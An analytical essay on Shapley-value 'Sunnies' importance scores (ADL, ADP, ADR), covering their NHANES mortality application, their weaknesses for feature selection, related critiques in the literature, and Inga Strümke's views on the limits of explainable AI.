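For $R^2$ the distortion is easy to correct. If the model is right and the noise is unrelated to the features, every ADL is the same fraction of the corresponding ADP, so an analyst can compare each feature's share of the total ADL with its share of the total ADP. For other measures, the analyst could shuffle the residuals, add them back to the predictions, and compute ADP from the result. If the model is right, these artificial labels should depend on the features as much as the real ones do. The paper does not discuss the problem or propose either correction.

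### Age and blood pressure in the mortality data

Noise matters much more in the paper's one application to real data, which uses NHANES I. This US health survey examined 14,407 people aged 25 to 75 and followed them until 1992, by which time 4,785 had died. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen used 16 of its features to train a Cox model in XGBoost. A Cox model predicts each person's risk of dying relative to others, and can learn from people who are still alive when the study ends.

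Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen trained the model on 3,370 people, half of them women, and tested it on 1,686 men, 3,547 women and a balanced set of 3,372. The training set and the two single-sex sets add up to 8,603 people, and they do not say what happened to the other 5,804 in the data. The balanced set is exactly twice the size of the men's set, so it probably contains the same men. Exact scores take a lot of computation, so they calculated them for only three features: age, systolic blood pressure and physical activity.

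Physical activity raised no concerns in any of the test sets. For blood pressure, ADP was significantly lower than ADL among women, but not among men or in the balanced set, and ADR was also significantly higher among women. The paper suggests that the model may represent the relation between blood pressure and mortality less well for women, even though the training data were balanced. Age had a higher ADP than ADL in all three sets, and the highest ADR.

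Label noise would produce the same result for age. People of the same age and blood pressure die at very different times, so survival depends less on age than even a perfect model's predictions would. The higher ADP is therefore not evidence that this model relies too much on age.

The high ADR for age is also doubtful as separate evidence, because the paper defines a residual as the difference between label and prediction. Here the labels are survival times and the predictions are logarithms of relative risk, so they have different units and run in opposite directions, since a higher risk means a shorter life. If the times are in years, they vary far more than the log risks, and the residual is mostly survival time. Age would then stand out in ADR simply because survival depends on age. Residuals designed for Cox models, which compare whether a person died with how likely the model made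 it, would have been a better choice. The loss of a Cox model is hard to explain with SHAP, because the loss for one person can depend on everyone else's label. One of the referees therefore saw ADR as promising for these models, but it would need a suitable residual.

The blood-pressure result is more credible, because noise normally makes ADP higher than ADL and here ADP was lower. Noise could explain the gap only if blood pressure had a negative score. But ADL and ADP can also differ simply because distance correlation changes when one replaces survival times with a curved function of them, such as log risk. Another possible explanation is that about two-thirds of the people in the survey had no recorded death, so only a minimum survival time is known for them. The Cox model allows for this, but distance correlation doesn't. If fewer women than men died during the study, as seems likely,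 this affects the women's labels more.

A gap that is significant among women but not among men is also weak evidence that the sexes differ, especially when the women's test set is twice as large. The paper compares ADR between the sexes directly, but that comparison uses the doubtful residuals.

Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen present the analysis as a proof of concept. They note that none of them is a medical expert, make no causal claim, and ask readers not to treat the analysis as medical literature. The SHAP software's notebook for the same data, *NHANES I Survival Model*, has a similar warning and adds that no one on the project has checked the measurements against current laboratory tests.

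### Errors that neither check detects

A referee suggested using the comparison of ADL and ADP as a modelling loop, in which an analyst keeps adjusting a model until the two match. With noisy data, however, even a perfect model may never match. A bad model can also match perfectly. Distance correlation is the same for $Y$ and $-Y$, so ADL and ADP match for a model that predicts the exact opposite of every label. ADR would reveal this error, because the residual is $2Y$. But a model that overestimates everyone's survival by five years passes both checks, because adding a constant changes neither ADP nor ADR. The average residual would reveal that mistake, so analysts should use these scores alongside ordinary measures of error.

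The scores also can't show which features a model uses. de Marchi, Kosorok and de Marchi (2024), in *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models*, describe a label that depends on two features, and a third feature that closely tracks their sum. Boosted trees split first on the third feature because it has the highest correlation with the label. Predictions based on it would depend on all three features in nearly the same way as the labels do, so ADP would look normal. This matters to someone who wants to know how the outcome arises, though perhaps not to someone who only wants accurate predictions. De Marchi and colleagues recommend refitting many strong models with and without each feature, and argue that only refitting can guarantee finding the features that belong to the true process.

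Measuring dependence instead of use is an advantage in another of their examples. A model may leave out race but include where people live, and an explanation of that model may give the false impression that there is no racial bias. An analyst who has data on race can still include it in an ADP calculation, even though race was not an input to the model. If the predictions differ by race because of where people live, the dependence measure will detect the difference.

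### Later uses

As of late 2026, no one outside the original team appears to have published an application or test of ADP or ADR. PeerJ lists 11 citations of the paper, but a citing paper need not have used the scores. *Analyzing handwriting legibility through hand kinematics*, for example, cites Fryer and colleagues on Shapley values, but gets its scores by replacing features with random values and retraining a model. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) cites their work among other Shapley methods and argues that such methods give misleading scores when features are correlated.

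The closest thing to an outside test of ADL is a feature-selection experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues, whose HSIC scores are essentially the same as ADL. Their results were mixed, and they did not use the scores to look for faults in a model. ADP closely resembles the kernel-based Shapley scores introduced in *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021), which measure how much a computer simulation's output depends on its inputs. The simulation's output plays the same role as a model's predictions.

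Some later work on drift has explained the fitted model instead. *Explanation Shift* (2022) uses a model's SHAP values to detect changes in the data, and *ShapShift* (2026) uses Shapley values to explain shifts in a model's predictions. In October 2026, *Ψ-Resilience* proposed another importance score that needs no model. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen wrote in 2021 that ADL, ADP and ADR would need further development to become standard tools, and there is little sign that anyone has done this for ADP and ADR.

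## How does the work fit Strümke's view of the limits of explainability?

In February 2021, while PeerJ was still reviewing the Sunnies paper, Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen released a preprint called *Shapley values for feature selection*. It criticises a common method of choosing which features to keep in a model, which is to give every feature a Shapley score and keep the few that score highest. The three had met people in universities and companies who relied too much on the axioms as a guarantee that this method works. They argue that the axioms don't guarantee this and can even hinder a good selection.

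Their first example is a shared taxi. Three passengers live along the same road, and the fare is 3 to the first home, 7 to the second and 10 to the third. A group's value is the fare to its furthest home. Passenger 1 adds 3 when nobody else is in the taxi yet and nothing otherwise, which averages 1 over all the orders in which the passengers could board. The same calculation gives passenger 2 a score of 3 and passenger 3 a score of 6. This is a sensible way to split the fare of 10.

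Suppose the passengers are features and the fare measures how well a model predicts. Feature 3 alone achieves the full 10, and the other two add nothing to it. They still score 3 and 1 because the average includes subsets without feature 3, which nobody selecting features would choose. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen reproduced this pattern in a simulation where the label was the largest of three variables plus noise. The variable with the highest mean did as well alone as all three together, yet it received only 325 of the 546 points.

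The taxi ranking at least puts the right feature first. In another example, features 2 and 3 are worth 7 each and only 7 together, while feature 1 is worth nothing alone but raises the value of any set containing another feature to 10. The scores are 2 for feature 1 and 4 for each of the others. Keeping the two highest-scoring features gives 7, while pairing either of them with feature 1 gives 10. In the simulations, this failure appeared only in a range of settings where the interactions were slightly stronger than the direct effects, and in the case the trio describe in detail, the scores were almost tied, at 0.50, 0.52 and 0.51.

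Two of the axioms help explain these results. Efficiency makes the scores add up to the value of the full set of features, but someone selecting features wants the value of the best small set. Symmetry gives two interchangeable features equal scores, even when either one makes the other redundant. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen conclude that calling such axioms "favourable and fair" may create "a significant potential for magical thinking" in explainable AI.

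### A redundant feature that comes first

The most troubling example has three independent features, $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$, each with variance 4. The label $Y$ is their sum plus a random error, also with variance 4. A fourth feature, $Z$, is the same sum plus a separate error with the same variance. Anyone who knows the three $X$ features learns nothing more about $Y$ from $Z$. The three $X$ features are the Markov boundary of $Y$, the smallest set of features that contains all the available information about it.

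With $R^2$ as the value function, $Z$ scores 0.26 and each $X$ only 0.16. The reason is easy to see from what $Z$ adds to each size of subset:

| Features already present | $R^2$ before | $R^2$ with $Z$ | Added by $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.563 | 0.563 |
| One $X$ | 0.250 | 0.583 | 0.333 |
| Two $X$ | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| All three $X$ | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0 |

The average of the last column is 0.26. The zero has only a quarter of the weight in this average, although it is the figure that matters to someone who can have all three $X$ features. The top three features are $Z$ and two of the $X$ features, which together explain 62.5% of the variance, compared with 75% for the three $X$ features.

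But $Z$ is the best single feature, and $Z$ with one $X$ feature beats any two $X$ features, by 58% to 50%. The best set of three does not include $Z$, so no ranking, by any method, could give the right selection at every size. Part of the problem therefore lies with ranking itself and not with Shapley values.

Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen also trained an XGBoost model on a million simulated observations. The average absolute SHAP value was 1.4 for $Z$ and 1.1 for each $X$, so SHAP again wrongly ranked $Z$ above each $X$. The SAGE scores were 1 for $Z$ and 4 for each $X$, which is the order the researchers wanted.

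SAGE's success probably depends on how the software handled missing features. If it fills them in based on their relation to the known features, as the original definition requires, a perfect model's SAGE values are the $R^2$ scores multiplied by the variance of $Y$. That gives 4.1 for $Z$ and 2.6 for each $X$, which is the wrong order again. Filling them in as if all the features were independent gives 0 for $Z$ and 4 for each $X$, close to the reported figures. If the software did this, SAGE got the order right because the fitted model hardly used $Z$, which Sunnies can't reflect because they are calculated without a fitted model.

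Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen credit the example to Ma and Tourani (2020), who used it in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* to prove that a feature outside the Markov boundary can score higher than the features inside it. In their second example, a feature $C$ takes one of four values and largely determines two others, $A$ and $B$, which determine the label's probabilities. $C$ scores 0.22, more than $A$ and $B$ combined (0.09 each), although it adds no information about the label once both are known. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen found that SHAP also ranked $C$ first, while SAGE gave it a score near zero.

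Changing $C$ would change $A$ and $B$, and therefore the label, whereas changing $Z$ would not affect the label. A high score for $C$ is a mistake if the aim is a compact set of predictors, but less obviously so if the aim is to find something worth changing.

One of the referees in PeerJ's review history, who objected to summing the marginal contributions, had pointed the trio to Ma and Tourani's work, calling it "our paper". The editor's decision is dated 5 January 2021, and the trio's preprint appeared on 22 February. The referee may have prompted the preprint, but the dates alone do not show this, and the trio could also have found Ma and Tourani's paper while surveying the literature.

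### Which objections reach Sunnies?

Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen did not test distance correlation or HSIC in their critique, but a short calculation shows that the $Z$ example affects at least some Sunnies. If the features are on a common scale and the Gaussian kernel is very wide, HSIC is proportional to the sum of the squared correlations between the label and each feature in the subset. Each feature then adds the same amount regardless of which other features are in the subset, so its Shapley score is proportional to its own squared correlation with the label. This squared correlation is 0.56 for $Z$ and 0.25 for each $X$, a wider gap than under $R^2$.

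The objection to efficiency also applies to distance correlation, and more strongly than to $R^2$, which never falls when a feature is added. In the earlier coin-flip example, adding an irrelevant flip lowered the distance correlation from 1 to 0.824. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to 0.824, although the user could restore the correlation to 1 by dropping that flip.

$Z$ does carry a lot of information about $Y$, so none of this makes Sunnies wrong as a description of the data. $Z$ matters to the hospital that wants to know which measurements to collect, because that is a question about selection.

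Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, make a broader case against Shapley values, and most of it applies to Sunnies because both concern the data-generating process. They ask why a score should depend on every subset when most subsets predict poorly, why importance should add up when features interact, and what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. The last question is harder to answer for Sunnies because a share of a distance correlation is not a share of variance. Verdinelli and Wasserman's objection to refitting a model thousands of times does not apply to Sunnies, but the number of subsets is still a problem.

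They prefer a measure called LOCO (leave out covariates), which is the increase in prediction error when one feature is removed from the full set. On the $R^2$ scale, LOCO gives $Z$ a score of 0 and each $X$ 0.125, as someone selecting features would want. But if two columns are identical, dropping either one doesn't increase the error, so both score zero and a careless user would discard both.

Defenders of Shapley values have emphasized this weakness. Williamson and Feng argued that their scores deal with correlated features because two such features get the same positive score instead of two zeros. Verdinelli and Wasserman accept that this happens but doubt that it solves the problem. In one of their examples, all the features are identical, and a feature with a coefficient of zero still gets a large score. They give this score as $\gamma^2d^2$, where $\gamma$ is the coefficient of each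 of the other features, but that is more than the total available. An equal share would be $\gamma^2(d-1)^2/d$. As they admit, their own standard is also open to dispute because it treats the regression coefficient as the right measure of importance in a linear model.

Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, propose a more modest test, that a feature should score zero exactly when it adds no information about the label beyond what the other features provide. Shapley values fail this test. In the paper's example, two features have a correlation of 0.6 and the label depends on only one of them, but SAGE gives the other a positive score. The paper also partly defends the use of Shapley values. The number of rooms in a house and its floor area carry overlapping information, and whether that should lower their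 scores depends on whether one wants to know what each contributes uniquely or how useful each is for predicting the price.

Sunnies fail the same test partly because they average contributions, as all Shapley methods do, and partly because a redundant feature can change distance correlation or HSIC even when it is added last. With the wide kernel, $Z$ adds as much to the three $X$ features as it does to an empty set. Replacing the Shapley average with a LOCO-style score would therefore not help, because the individual contributions do not show which features are redundant either. Ma and Tourani's result that a single marginal contribution of zero rules out a direct link between feature and label does not apply to Sunnies, because it requires a value function that changes only when a feature adds new information.

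In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) criticize the use of Shapley values for a different purpose, explaining a single prediction by a fitted classifier. One of their classifiers outputs the value of $x_2$ when $x_1=1$ and the value of $x_3$ when $x_1=0$. For the input (1, 0, 1), the first two values determine the output, so they call $x_3$ irrelevant. Direct calculation nevertheless gives $x_3$ a Shapley value of 0.125, compared with −0.25 for $x_1$ and −0.375 for $x_2$. They found other classifiers where irrelevant features outrank relevant ones.

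This objection does not apply directly to Sunnies, since they do not explain single predictions and $x_3$ does matter to this classifier as a whole. One can also dispute the definition of relevance. To someone who does not yet know $x_1$, learning that $x_3=1$ makes an output of 1 more likely, and the Shapley value reflects this.

Others have tried to repair Shapley values instead of replacing them. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) keeps the axioms but measures how a model's prediction changes when someone sets a feature to a value, rather than just observing it. If a model used only the three $X$ features, $Z$ would then get no credit, because setting $Z$ leaves them unchanged, while $C$ would keep its credit as an indirect cause. This requires at least partial knowledge of what causes what, the kind of assumption Sunnies are meant to avoid.

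### What Strümke says on her own

Strümke's public comments are mostly about trained models. In her popular book *Maskiner som tenker* (*Machines that Think*, 2023), she says that the main problem is that "it's impossible to explain something complicated in simple terms" (reprinted in English in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Intelligence explained*). She compares the attempt to drawing a cube as a square, which lacks a dimension. Every explanation simplifies, and somebody has to decide what to leave out.

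In the accompanying interview, Strümke gives three reasons for wanting explanations anyway: people need to understand a system to protect their own interests, models may have found answers that humans have not, and the law requires them. She also rejects the question of how to trust AI decisions. She compares it to asking whether to trust a quadratic equation, because she thinks trust belongs between actors.

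Strümke makes a related point about responsibility in the book's opening story. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. In the prologue to the German edition, Strümke writes that "the computer made a mistake" is far too simple an explanation and obscures who was responsible. The car's software produced only numbers, and engineers had chosen the threshold at which the car would stop.

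In the slides for her talk *Explaining AI*, which date from after April 2021, Strümke uses the same taxi example and the same scores of 1, 3 and 6. She calls Shapley values "the fair and unique way" to divide the cost, then replaces the passengers with features. The slides do not include the trio's warning about selection, though she may have given it aloud. She does write that a convincing story is not necessarily the truth, and that "we don't even know what we expect from an explanation". In one discussion question, she asks what weaknesses a feature ranking has when a bank uses it to explain a loan decision.

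That November she gave a seminar on the same subject. BI's announcement, *Explainable AI* (2021), describes the approach as based on "one of the crown jewels of cooperative game theory". She was still presenting Shapley values as a worthwhile tool nine months after the critical preprint.

In some of her later research, Strümke looks inside models instead of scoring their inputs. She and Patrik Hammersborg studied a chess-playing network in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022). The usual way to detect a concept is to collect examples with and without it, then train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart using the network's internal activity. If the classifier succeeds, the network has some representation of the concept, although the network may not use it. In *Concept backpropagation* (2023), Hammersborg and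 Strümke alter an input to strengthen a concept inside the network, so that a person can see what the network has learned to associate with that concept. Concept-based explanations can express ideas that no single input column contains, but someone still has to choose which concepts to look for.

Strümke still works with feature scores. Her NTNU publication list, *Inga Strumke*, includes a 2022 paper that compares causal with ordinary Shapley values for a robot and a 2025 paper that uses SHAP to explain the recognition of human activities. According to its title, the 2025 paper validates the SHAP results with perturbation, which means changing the inputs and observing the effect.

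Strümke's statements in 2026 are mostly about AI and society, but a few concern understanding AI. In a press release that Rognsvåg quotes, she said people should know that AI is not magic and can be understood. She also said that most frontier research happens behind closed doors. In her speech accepting the Akademikerprisen, she asked whether knowledge is valuable when people can use it, or only when they have it in their heads.

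In August, Strümke argued on a panel with John Markus Lervik, the founder of the software company Cognite, that a company cannot stop a language model from being probabilistic. Ruud (2026) replied in Computerworld, in *Strümke har rett om språkmodellen, men overdriver*, that she is right about the model but overstates what follows. If a customer's balance comes from the accounting system, it stays the same even when the model's wording varies. Ruud has an interest in the matter because he or she runs an AI company, but the distinction between a model and the system around it is sound. That distinction addresses a worry about reliability but leaves open whether anyone can explain the model.

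### Setting the two side by side

Strümke does not mention Sunnies or connect the joint papers with her public warnings in any of these statements, so any such connection is an inference. Fryer is the first author of all three papers, so it would be wrong to read them as an early statement of Strümke's personal views.

The cube describes Sunnies quite well. The averaging leaves out which combinations of features mattered, and somebody has to choose the dependence measure, which determines the kinds of relation that count most. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen's complaint that people treat axioms as guarantees resembles Strümke's own complaint about trusting equations, since in both cases people rely on mathematics to make a judgement they should make themselves.

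But Strümke's claim is more sweeping than anything in the joint papers. There, Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen argue that a particular score can be wrong for a particular purpose, and that its relevance depends on what one puts into the formula. This suggests a more hopeful reading of her image. A square is a poor drawing of a cube, but it is an accurate drawing of one face, and it doesn't mislead someone who has asked only about that face. Her comparison is also about models too complicated for people to grasp, whereas the problem in the $Z$ example arises with four features and a one-line formula.
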